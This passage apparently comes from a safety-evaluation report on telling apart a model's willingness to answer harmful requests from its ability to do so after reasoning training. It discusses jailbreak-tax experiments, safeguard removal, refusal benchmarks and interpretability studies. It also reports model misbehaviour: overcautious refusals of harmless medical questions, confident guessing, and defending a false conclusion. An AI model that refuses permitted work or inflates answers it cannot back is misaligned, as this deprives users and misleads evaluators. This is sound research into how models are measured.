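Extra detail also creates more chances for error. Suppose each step in a plan has an independent 95% chance of being right. A ten-step plan would be entirely right about 60% of the time, and a thirty-step plan about 21%. If reasoning training led a model to write thirty steps instead of ten without making each step more reliable, its plans would look better but fail more often. This comparison somewhat overstates the longer plan's disadvantage, because a short plan may leave the reader to work out missing steps, and a skilled reader can catch some mistakes.

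Judges without expertise may not notice such errors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much weight language models give to sources with impossible statistics. Whether reasoning was on or off, the models weighted these sources almost the same as sources with valid statistics, but they gave more weight to sources that were presented plausibly. A judge model with this weakness would give credit for details that look precise but are wrong, though the study didn't test the grading of harmful answers.

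SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had three experts with PhDs question pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in April 2026. The model's scientific knowledge impressed them. In one case, however, it misread a paper and drew a false conclusion that a layperson would probably have believed, and it kept defending that conclusion until someone pointed out the error.

### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

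Dangerous requests rarely have known answers, so it is hard to measure whether a model's responses to them are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by training models to refuse harmless questions in school mathematics or multiple-choice biology. They then used jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse) and compared the models' accuracy with that of the original models.

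The study defines three quantities:

JailUtil = share of answers that are correct, counting only questions the model answered after the jailbreak

BaseUtil = share of all questions that the original model, without the artificial refusal, answers correctly

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

JTax, the *jailbreak tax*, is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost. Suppose the original model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, so BaseUtil is 0.80. After a jailbreak, the refusing version answers 500 questions and gets 300 of those right, so JailUtil is 0.60. JTax is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25.

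Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse mathematics questions, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the questions with the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. To check that this hadn't damaged other abilities, they tested the smaller 8B model on subjects it was still allowed to answer. The version fine-tuned to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% for the original.

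The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the jailbreak. Some jailbreaks caused almost none, which shows that the artificial refusal had left the underlying ability intact. Others reduced accuracy by up to 92% of its original level, even though the model had stopped refusing. How often a jailbreak got an answer was not consistently related to how much accuracy was lost.

#### Two limits of the formula

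BaseUtil covers all the questions, while JailUtil covers only the answered ones, which may be easier than average. In the example above, if the original model had scored 0.90 on the 500 answered questions, the true loss on them would be a third instead of a quarter. Some of the jailbreaks got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, so this could matter a lot. Calculating both figures on the same questions would fix the mismatch.

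Multiple-choice questions also limit how large the loss can appear. Llama 3.1 70B initially scored 79.2% on the biology questions, which had four options each. If it had lost all its knowledge and guessed at random, it would still score 25%, a measured loss of only about 68%. Mathematics questions with free-form answers don't have this problem.

### Using the design to test reasoning training

Researchers could use the same design to test whether reasoning training makes a model's answers more accurate on requests it would normally refuse. This is a proposal, since Nikolić and colleagues didn't compare models before and after reasoning training.

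An evaluator would train both the exact model that reasoning training started from and the model it produced to refuse questions on the same harmless subject, using the same examples. The evaluator would then use the same method to get both models to answer, and compare their accuracy on the questions both answered. Each model would also be tested without the artificial refusal to measure its BaseUtil.

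Rearranging the formula gives

JailUtil = BaseUtil × (1 − JTax)

so accuracy can rise because the model knows or works out more, or because it loses less when it answers something it was taught to refuse. Suppose BaseUtil rises from 0.60 to 0.72 and JTax falls from 25% to 12.5%. JailUtil then rises from 0.45 to 0.63. If JTax had stayed at 25%, it would have reached only 0.54. An ordinary capability test measures BaseUtil alone and would miss the rest of the gain.

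The loss could realistically be smaller. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average loss on harmless biology questions was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. But those two models differ in much more than reasoning, and Nikolić and colleagues had found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

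RLVR rewards correct mathematics directly, so a gain on mathematics questions would be weak evidence of gains in other fields. Biology or chemistry questions with fixed answers would be a better stand-in for technical misuse.

Installing the refusal could also damage the reasoning model more than the starting model. When Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on short refusals, its benchmark accuracy fell by roughly half. If something similar happened here, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that reasoning training had added little. The evaluator would therefore need to run the check on permitted subjects on both versions and include some hard reasoning problems. Using a standing instruction to refuse instead would leave the weights unchanged, but the two versions might not follow it equally well.

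#### Harmless sums that sound harmful

Nikolić and colleagues also built a test that relies on a model's existing refusals. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs or drug trafficking, without changing the numbers or the answer. In a control set, they replaced the harmful terms with unicorns and magic potions to check whether strange wording alone confused the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the harmful-sounding problems. When made to answer, it lost up to 26% of its accuracy relative to the control set.

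Researchers could give these problems to a model before and after reasoning training, without a jailbreak, and measure willingness by the share of problems it answers and accuracy by the share of those answers that are correct. Neither measure would require a judge to rate the quality of the answers.

An evaluator would have to choose the problems differently, though. Nikolić and colleagues reworded each one up to five times, until the model they were testing refused it. If the evaluator chose problems the starting model had refused, the later version would probably refuse fewer of them by chance alone. Choosing them with an unrelated model would avoid this. A fall in refusals would also be hard to interpret, because a model that reasons well might notice that adding up imaginary bombs is harmless.

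### Tests that stand in for dangerous requests

Most evaluators instead use questions about subjects close to a dangerous task. The table compares the main kinds.

| Kind of test | Examples | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | Picks one of four answers | Finding an answer without options, or writing a plan |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | VCT, HPCT, MBCT | Selects every correct statement about a practical problem | Explaining a solution in full, or carrying it out |
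| Protocol repair | BioLP-Bench, open-ended ProtocolQA | Finds or fixes an error in a laboratory procedure | Writing a procedure from nothing |
| Free answers graded on an expert rubric | World Class Biology | Answers in its own words | Any error that the rubric doesn't anticipate |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models almost never refused these questions when given the answer options, but refused a substantial share without them. Their multiple-choice answers were about as accurate on questions they often refused in open form as on ones they never refused. A WMDP score from models like these therefore measures knowledge and reflects very little about willingness to answer. This makes it useful for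 isolating the capability effect, but a rise in the score isn't evidence that safeguards have weakened.

A model may refuse a question even when it comes with answer options. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which uses this format. Evaluators should therefore count refusals on every test.

WMDP is also a poor test of the benefits of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much more accurate five Claude models were when they reasoned first, using the best prompt for it, than when they answered immediately. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on WMDP's biology questions, 7 on virology troubleshooting and 25 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model could therefore become much better at working through problems while its WMDP score barely changed.

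Specialists wrote the troubleshooting tests to cover practical knowledge that textbooks often omit. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, some with images, about experiments and laboratory methods. The HPCT covers practical work with high-concern pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers more general techniques. A model must select all the correct statements and no others, so with five statements, a random selection would be right once in 32 tries on average. The VCT excludes overtly hazardous material, so a high score shows only skill that might transfer to a dangerous project.

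Written answers come closer to what a user would receive, but someone has to grade them. SecureBio's World Class Biology test uses a rubric that lists what each answer must contain and what it must not. The second list matters for reasoning models because a rubric that only credited correct points would favour a long answer that included them along with several serious mistakes.

None of these tests checks whether a person could use the answer to do the work, which takes trials with human participants.

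### Reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same tests

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives one of the most direct comparisons, because Meta gave four open models the same tests. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder are non-reasoning models. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, run at its high reasoning setting, and Meta's own Code World Model (CWM), a smaller model trained to reason about code. The table shows the percentage each model got correct.

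| Test | Specialists | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | not given | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| WMDP chemistry | not given | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 64.6 |
| MBCT | 33.0 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 32.7 |
| HPCT | 31.0 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.2 |
| VCT, text questions only | 22.0 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 23.8 |
| BioLP-Bench | not given | 15.9 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
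| Meta's protocol questions | not given | 46.0 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 43.6 |

gpt-oss-120b did no better than Llama 4 Maverick on WMDP. But it beat the better non-reasoning model by 13.4 points on virology troubleshooting and by 9.1 points on BioLP-Bench, where a model must find the mistake that would ruin an experiment. These results are consistent with reasoning helping models use knowledge more than it adds to it.

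The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3-Coder matched gpt-oss-120b on Meta's multiple-choice questions about protocols, which also test practical procedures. CWM came second on BioLP-Bench but last on every other test in the table. Meta ran CWM without its usual instruction to reason first because it seemed to score better that way. Its results may therefore not reflect its full reasoning. The models also differ in size, training data and developer. The margins of error on the troubleshooting tests are 6 to 9 points for each model, and the specialists answered only questions in their own fields. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that reasoning training caused the lead.

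Newer models score higher. SecureBio tested a pre-release GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, and it scored 52.0% on the full VCT, 56.2% on the MBCT and 64.7% on the HPCT. It beat every specialist who had taken the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the Beam model's scores as 52% on the text-only VCT, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 61% on the HPCT. These scores show how much models have improved since the specialists set their baselines, but neither source reports matching scores for versions without reasoning training.

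#### Switching reasoning on and off

The effect of turning on a model's reasoning depends on the task. In *GenomeQA* (2026), which asks harmless questions about DNA sequences, GPT-5.1's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 43.97% to 52.30% with reasoning on. The gain differed for Qwen3-Max, the other model tested, and the paper attributes this difference to how much each model already knew about the subject.

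In *CT0* (2026), reasoning made almost no difference to how many of 171 cybersecurity subtasks two large models completed. Mistral Large 4 completed 93 with and without reasoning, and alias3-max completed 97 with it and 96 without. Alias3-max also solved 17 of 40 complete challenges with reasoning, compared with 13 without, but each model had only one attempt per subtask, so this increase could be due to chance. The models could also take five turns at each subtask, and seeing the result of one action before choosing the next may have partly substituted for written reasoning.

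#### Choosing an answer and writing one

The format of a test can change how a model compares with experts. OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that every model it tested on multiple-choice virology questions, including the non-reasoning GPT-4o, scored above the human average of 40%.

The results were different when models had to write their own corrections to faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI turned 108 ProtocolQA questions into open-ended ones and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs. No version of o3 or o4-mini reached the experts' consensus score of 54%. Only one, a helpful-only version of o3 that could browse the web, reached their median of 42%. Recognising a correct fix is easier than producing one, so a model that beats experts on multiple-choice questions may still write procedures that fail.

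OpenAI saw the same weakness in gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further with reinforcement learning to estimate the most harm it could do. It became very good at writing long answers about biology but still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

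Their written-answer results also show why a score should be reported with a refusal count. On one test, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the further-trained version beat the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute improvements during training partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater ability. The zero doesn't measure how well the released model could have answered, so the rise on that test doesn't show a gain in knowledge.

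### More attempts without greater accuracy

A model can also get more answers right simply by trying more questions. The share of all questions it gets right is

share correct = attempt rate × accuracy per attempt

which has the same form as p × q. Suppose a model attempts 400 of 1,000 questions before reasoning training and gets 160 right. Afterwards it still gets 160 of those 400 right, but it also attempts 500 harder questions and gets 75 of them right.

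| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 400 | 900 |
| Correct answers | 160 | 235 |
| Wrong answers | 240 | 665 |
| Share of all questions correct | 16.0% | 23.5% |
| Accuracy per attempt | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy on the 400 shared questions | 40.0% | 40.0% |

The overall score rises by almost half, although the model does no better on any question it attempted before. The number of wrong answers nearly triples.

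Reasoning models do behave this way on factual questions. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it "attempt inflation" in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared accuracy on the questions that both models in a comparison had attempted. The totals differ between families, so only models in the same family can be compared.

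| Family | Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Ordinary chat model | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| | Distilled from R1 | 102 | 10.5% |
| | Trained by reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary chat model | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| | Distilled from R1 | 76 | 17.5% |
| | Trained by reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
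| | R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The Qwen reasoning models attempted far more questions, but their accuracy on the shared ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well than before. R1 also attempted more questions than V3, but it was 7.1 points more accurate on the shared ones and its confidence was better calibrated. R1 had other training that V3 lacked, so its reasoning training may not account for the whole improvement.

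Results from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 suggest that more reinforcement learning may continue the trend. On PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts about people, o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% falsely, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. If these are shares of all the questions, which seems likely from the figures, o1 attempted about 63% of them and o3 about 92%. Accuracy per attempt then fell from roughly 75% to 64%, although o3 gave more correct answers. OpenAI also noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, but said that the cause needed more research.

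#### Why the reward encourages guessing

In the basic form of RLVR, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing and may earn the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that had no answer because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the models' rate of declining these problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training set largely restored the models' tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

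"I don't know" responses and safety refusals both leave a harmful request unanswered, but for different reasons. If reasoning training makes a model guess more often, its compliance rate on harmful requests could rise without any drop in safety refusals. Evaluators should label the two kinds of response separately and measure the accuracy of the newly attempted answers, since these may be mostly wrong.

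#### When refusals hide accuracy

Counting refusals as wrong answers can have the opposite effect and make a capable model look weak. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models harmless medical questions and scored them against fixed answer keys. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, with 79.7%, against 94.3% to 96.0% for the others. But it refused 17.4% of the questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. The other three models all correctly answered 83.3% of the questions that Fable 5 missed, so difficulty doesn't explain most of its shortfall.

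When refusals are left out, the remaining questions may not be typical. On a rare-disease test, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused cases with more neutral wording, it answered 104, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them. The other models' rates on the full test were 20.9% to 27.7%, but Okonkwo and colleagues warn against treating the two sets of cases as equivalent. Claude Opus 4's high score on HPCT needs the same caution, because it covers only the few questions the model answered.

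A model can also give help in a reply that begins with a refusal. On a set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't assist and then offered an alternative that partly or fully solved the original task. On several tasks, its share of correct work was higher than its share of runs without a refusal. Scoring every such reply as zero would understate both how often the model helped and how accurate that help was.

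An evaluator studying reasoning training should therefore grade any substance in a reply, even if the reply opens with a refusal. The evaluator should report how many questions each version of the model attempted, how many it got right and wrong, and how accurate it was on the questions both versions attempted. Both versions should also get the same number of tries and the same length limit. Tu and colleagues found that several published gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared under matched conditions.

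## Dividing a before-and-after change between the two effects

An evaluator who has p and q for the versions before and after reasoning training can work out how much of the change in the expected harm score comes from each. Write p₀ and q₀ for the old version's compliance rate and conditional severity, and p₁ and q₁ for the new version's. Then

change in score = (p₁ − p₀)(q₀ + q₁)/2 + (q₁ − q₀)(p₀ + p₁)/2

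The first term, the willingness effect, is the change in compliance rate multiplied by the average of the two severities. The second term, the capability effect, is the change in severity multiplied by the average of the two compliance rates.

Suppose training raises the invented model's compliance rate from 0.25 to 0.50 and its severity from 0.40 to 0.60. The score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the increase of 0.20 divides into

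willingness effect = 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125

capability effect = 0.20 × 0.375 = 0.075

### Why the formula averages two orders

When the two factors change one at a time, how far each one moves the score depends on which changes first.

| Order | Willingness effect | Capability effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance changes first, then severity | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Severity changes first, then compliance | 0.15 | 0.05 |
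| Average of the two orders | 0.125 | 0.075 |

The difference comes from a joint effect of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, which exists only because the model gives more answers and those answers are also better. Whichever factor changes second gets all of it. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the same problem in a method that economists use to explain differences in income. The symmetric formula gives half of the joint effect to each factor.

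The order can determine which effect looks larger. If p doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 and q doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, the factor that changes first gets 0.06 and the other gets 0.12. The symmetric split gives each 0.09.

Demographers and economists call the symmetric version a Kitagawa decomposition, after a 1955 paper. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses it to check results from a version that reports the joint effect as a third term. For the invented model, the three terms would be 0.10 for willingness, 0.05 for capability and 0.05 for the joint effect.

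Averaging over orders also has a basis in game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint result among the players who produced it. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains how the Shapley value justifies the average from stated principles. But *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) points out that the average can be the same whether the two orders agree or disagree widely. Evaluators should therefore publish the results from both orders along with the average.

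### What the split can't see

The formula counts any change in q as capability, even when q changes only because the model answers different prompts. In the earlier example, where the model improved on every shared prompt but also started answering 40 harder ones, the formula gives a capability effect of about −0.07.

The evaluator needs to know how well the old model would have answered the prompts it refused. Training only removed refusals if those answers would have been as good as the new model's, but it also added ability if they would have been nonsense. Comparing the two released versions can't show which happened. If the old model refused everything, q₀ is undefined and the formula can't be used.

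### The two-by-two design

Developers can divide the change between the two effects by measuring ability and refusal separately in each version, then pairing each version's refusals with each version's answers, which gives four combinations. The released versions show which prompts are refused, and a helpful-only model built from each version answers every prompt, including the refused ones.

Suppose the invented model answers 50 of 200 requests before training, and the same 50 plus 50 more afterwards. The helpful-only models' average severities are:

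| Requests | Old ability | New ability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that both versions answer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 that only the new version answers | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The other 100 requests score zero because both released versions refuse them. Averaging over all 200 gives four scores:

| | Old refusals | New refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Old ability | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| New ability | 0.125 | 0.30 |

Moving from the old refusals to the new ones adds 0.15 with the old ability and 0.175 with the new, so the willingness effect is their average, 0.1625. Moving from the old ability to the new adds 0.025 with the old refusals and 0.05 with the new, so the capability effect is 0.0375. This capability effect is half of what the formula gave for the same released models. The old model could already write good answers to the extra 50 requests, but this didn't show because it refused them.

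If the released versions were the same but the old helpful-only model had averaged only 0.20 on those 50 requests, the willingness effect would be 0.1125 and the capability effect 0.0875.

The same calculation works prompt by prompt. Let a₀ and a₁ be 1 if the old or new version answers a prompt and 0 if it refuses, or the share of its replies that are answers if there are several. Let s₀ and s₁ be the severities of the two helpful-only answers. Then

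willingness effect = average of (a₁ − a₀)(s₀ + s₁)/2

capability effect = average of (s₁ − s₀)(a₀ + a₁)/2

Outside researchers rarely have helpful-only models, but they can get all four cells by training a model to refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did. The researchers would need to train in the refusal first, then give the same reasoning training to the refusing copy and an unaltered one. Testing the unaltered copy before and after reasoning training shows the old and new ability, and testing the refusing copy shows how many refusals survive.

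### How close published studies come

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiplied compliance by accuracy for open models with and without their safeguards. They measured compliance on dangerous open-ended questions, including 283 about biological weapons, and accuracy on the harmless multiple-choice questions of WMDP. They scored accuracy from the probability the model gave each option, so a refusal couldn't lower the score.

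In the Llama 3 family, biology accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy but typically raised compliance from below 5% to as much as 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for nearly every model with safeguards, regardless of size, but grew with model size when safeguards were removed.

Refusals can easily hide a capability effect. A rise in accuracy from 0.55 to 0.85 adds 0.285 to the product of compliance and accuracy when compliance is 95%, but only 0.015 when it is 5%.

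Dombrowski and colleagues call the product a proxy because its two factors come from different questions. If models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, the product is too high. The study also compares models with different sizes and safeguards, not models before and after reasoning training.

It found that removing safeguards either left the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions almost unchanged or cut it by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal the loss. Evaluators should therefore check that the helpful-only and released versions do equally well on prompts that both answer.

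Two other studies taught reasoning models to refuse again, which approximates the cell that combines new ability with old refusals. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) raised the full-refusal rate of a distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 model from 26.5% to 81.0% on one set of unsafe prompts, and reports that general ability stayed strong. *ThinkSafe* cut harmful responses from Qwen3-4B on HarmBench from 38.21% to 9.63%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. A model can therefore regain refusals without losing its new reasoning ability. But these refusals may cover different prompts from those the starting model refused, so neither model is an exact match for the cell.

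Developers could fill all four cells but seldom publish the data. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that leading companies rarely evaluate a model both with and without its safeguards, and that their published results are often too vague to inform policy.

### Attributing the change to reasoning training

Dividing a change into two effects doesn't establish what caused it. Each of these controls rules out a different alternative explanation.

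| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The exact starting model as the "before" version | Differences in earlier training |
| A copy given the same amount of non-reasoning training | Changes that any further training would cause |
| Matched data and compute | Differences between datasets or training lengths that look like differences between methods |
| Reasoning on and off | Mistaking the effect of writing out reasoning for a change in the weights |
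| Equal token limits | Replies that look like refusals because the model ran out of room |
| Two sets of replies from the same model | Sampling and judging noise |
| Several training runs | The luck of a single run |

Cho and colleagues didn't match data or compute across methods. Harmful answers rose by 0.19 more in one of their supervised versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct than in the other, and the smaller rise was only 0.11 larger than the RLVR version's. The data or the amount of training may therefore matter as much as the choice between supervised learning and RLVR.

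Equal compute also doesn't guarantee equal learning. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate replies, so a model trained that way may have improved less by the time the compute runs out. A study should report whether it matched models on compute or on final accuracy, and ideally make both comparisons.

#### Changed weights or written reasoning

Turning reasoning on and off shows only what the written reasoning adds. To estimate roughly what changed in the weights, an evaluator should also compare the starting model with the trained model when its reasoning is off.

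*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* sampled 32 replies per prompt from four open reasoning models with reasoning on, and another 32 with it off. The majority verdict, refusal or compliance, was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of prompts. Turning reasoning on generally made three of the models comply more and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

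A simple classifier could also predict the final verdict from a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. It scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yong and Bach found something similar when they compared a model before and after reasoning training. At the last token of a harmful prompt, their measure of compliance was strongly negative in the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and strongly positive in the reasoning-trained model, s1.1-7B, before it had written any reasoning.

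So reasoning training may change refusals largely by changing how the model processes the prompt, and a study that only switches reasoning on and off would miss most of that effect. But the early signal doesn't determine whether a model refuses in every case, since Yin and colleagues increased refusals in two distilled models just by cutting their reasoning short.

#### Token limits and claims of no change

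Both versions should have the same token limit, and it should be high enough that few replies from either are cut off.

To check the whole procedure, an evaluator can collect two sets of replies from one model and analyse them as if they came from different models. Both effects should be close to zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change.

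That second step matters because failing to detect a rise in harm isn't evidence that harm stayed the same. Cho and colleagues cite high p-values to support their claim that RLVR maintains safety, but those p-values came from a test for an increase, so a high value means only that the test didn't detect one. Their narrow confidence interval is better evidence, although it describes an average over very different runs.

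### Intervals for the two effects

The evaluator can also get an interval for each effect by resampling prompts, as for a change in refusals. Each time a prompt is drawn, the sample includes every version's replies to it. The evaluator recalculates both effects for at least 1,000 samples and uses the range of the middle 95% of results for each effect as its interval.

If the test set includes several wordings of one question, the evaluator should draw each question with all its wordings, because the wordings aren't independent. Treating them as independent can make the standard errors much too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones.

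*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which usually narrows the interval. Collecting more replies per prompt also narrows it. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over several answers to each question on a 164-question programming test reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

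In the two-by-two example, suppose the differences between old and new severity have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group of 50 requests. The 95% interval for the capability effect of 0.0375 is then about 0.02 to 0.06. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Checking for bias in the judge requires a second judge, and measuring differences between training runs requires repeating the training.

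### Whether refusal and ability are separate inside a model

The two-by-two design assumes that it makes sense to combine one version's ability with the other's refusals. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, offers some support for this assumption.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusals to a single direction, or pattern, in the network's internal activity. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless instructions. The researchers scored refusals and harmful content separately, which few studies did at the time.

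Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness separate from the one for refusal. To distinguish the two, they gave a model a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected its internal judgment of harm.

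A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer, so the refusal direction might control only the words that usually open a refusal. The researchers agreed that its influence may be that shallow.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) later located the two processes in different parts of a multilingual model. The signal for harm peaks in the middle layers, while the signal for refusal grows towards the last ones. The directions of the two signals are almost unrelated, with a cosine of at most 0.10, where 1 would mean they were identical.

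Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what refusals depend on in four open models and found that it varies. OLMo 3's refusals depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, and Llama's on broader moral content. The result for Qwen was unclear. In GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, the chain of thought could move the model toward or away from refusing. Only the OLMo 3 result comes from a full causal test, on 42 pairs of requests.

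#### The pruning study

These studies concern refusing requests and recognising harm, but the split also requires that the ability to produce harmful answers be separate from both. Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested this directly in an April 2026 study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They estimated how much each weight in a model contributed to harmful answers, then set the most important ones to zero, sparing any that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

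Harmful answers became much rarer or less useful, even when the researchers prevented the model from refusing. When it couldn't refuse, it often produced incoherent text. It could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, and it did about as well as before on most ordinary benchmarks. Removing weights that supported refusal weakened refusals but left the model's ability to write harmful answers intact.

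Orgad and colleagues then repeated the test on OLMo 3 at successive stages of training. In the early stages, pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse. Its separate effect on the production of harmful answers appeared once preference training began, which suggests that safety training helps create the separation.

The study has several limits. It shows that the removed weights are necessary for harmful answers but not that they are sufficient, since a model with only those weights would not work at all. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions, including some about personal finance. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge had survived. The same method failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities.

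If harmful answers draw on the same knowledge as harmless ones, reasoning training that makes a model better at using its knowledge could improve both, even if a small set of weights controls whether the model gives harmful answers.

#### How far this supports the split

Training can change both mechanisms even when they are separate. In Yong and Bach's experiment, a single sentence of self-jailbreaking raised the compliance measure and lowered the harmfulness measure. *HARC* (2026) deliberately links the two during training to make refusals more robust.

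Internal measurements also need controls. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified attention heads that support refusal and checked that removing them reduced refusals more than removing random heads did. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) ran a similar check. It reduced one model's learned tendency to flatter users by 62%, but the model's refusals of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, and altering random features could raise them as much. Researchers therefore still need to measure p, even when a model's eagerness to please seems a plausible explanation for how it responds to harmful requests.

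Evidence from interpretability research supports measuring refusal and ability separately, but it can't show how much of a particular score change comes from each. Most of this evidence comes from chat models rather than from models before and after reasoning training.

### A one-page reporting template

The right-hand column is filled in for the invented model.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
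| Versions compared | Chat model, and the same model after RLVR on mathematics |
| Control model | Same chat model, same compute, non-reasoning training |
| Training runs per method | 3 |
| Prompts and replies | 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, 10 replies each |
| Settings | Same temperature and token limit; share of replies cut off, by version |
| Reply labels | Refusals, partial answers, full answers, off-topic replies and empty replies, counted separately |
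| Compliance rate (p) | 0.25 before, 0.50 after |
| Conditional severity (q) | 0.40 before, 0.60 after, with the full spread of ratings |
| Severity on shared prompts | 0.40 before, 0.50 after, on 50 prompts |
| Symmetric split | Willingness 0.125, capability 0.075 |
| Split in each order | 0.10 and 0.10; 0.15 and 0.05 |
| Two-by-two split | Willingness 0.1625, capability 0.0375 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06) |
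| Reasoning on and off | p and q for the new version in each mode |
| Judge | Model, instructions, cut-off, agreement with experts on answered prompts |
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers on stand-in questions, by version |
| Same-model check | Both effects when one model is compared with itself |

A study without helpful-only models should leave the two-by-two row blank and say that its capability effect may include selection.

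### Signs that a claimed split is unsound

A common error is to calculate the refusal rate as one minus the attack success rate. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, this would have more than doubled GPT-6-Luna's calculated refusal rate, because many of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The two rates can also change by different amounts. In one adversarial test, GPT-5.5's refusals fell from 80% to 6% when it ran inside a chemistry framework, while successful attacks rose from 2% to 60%.

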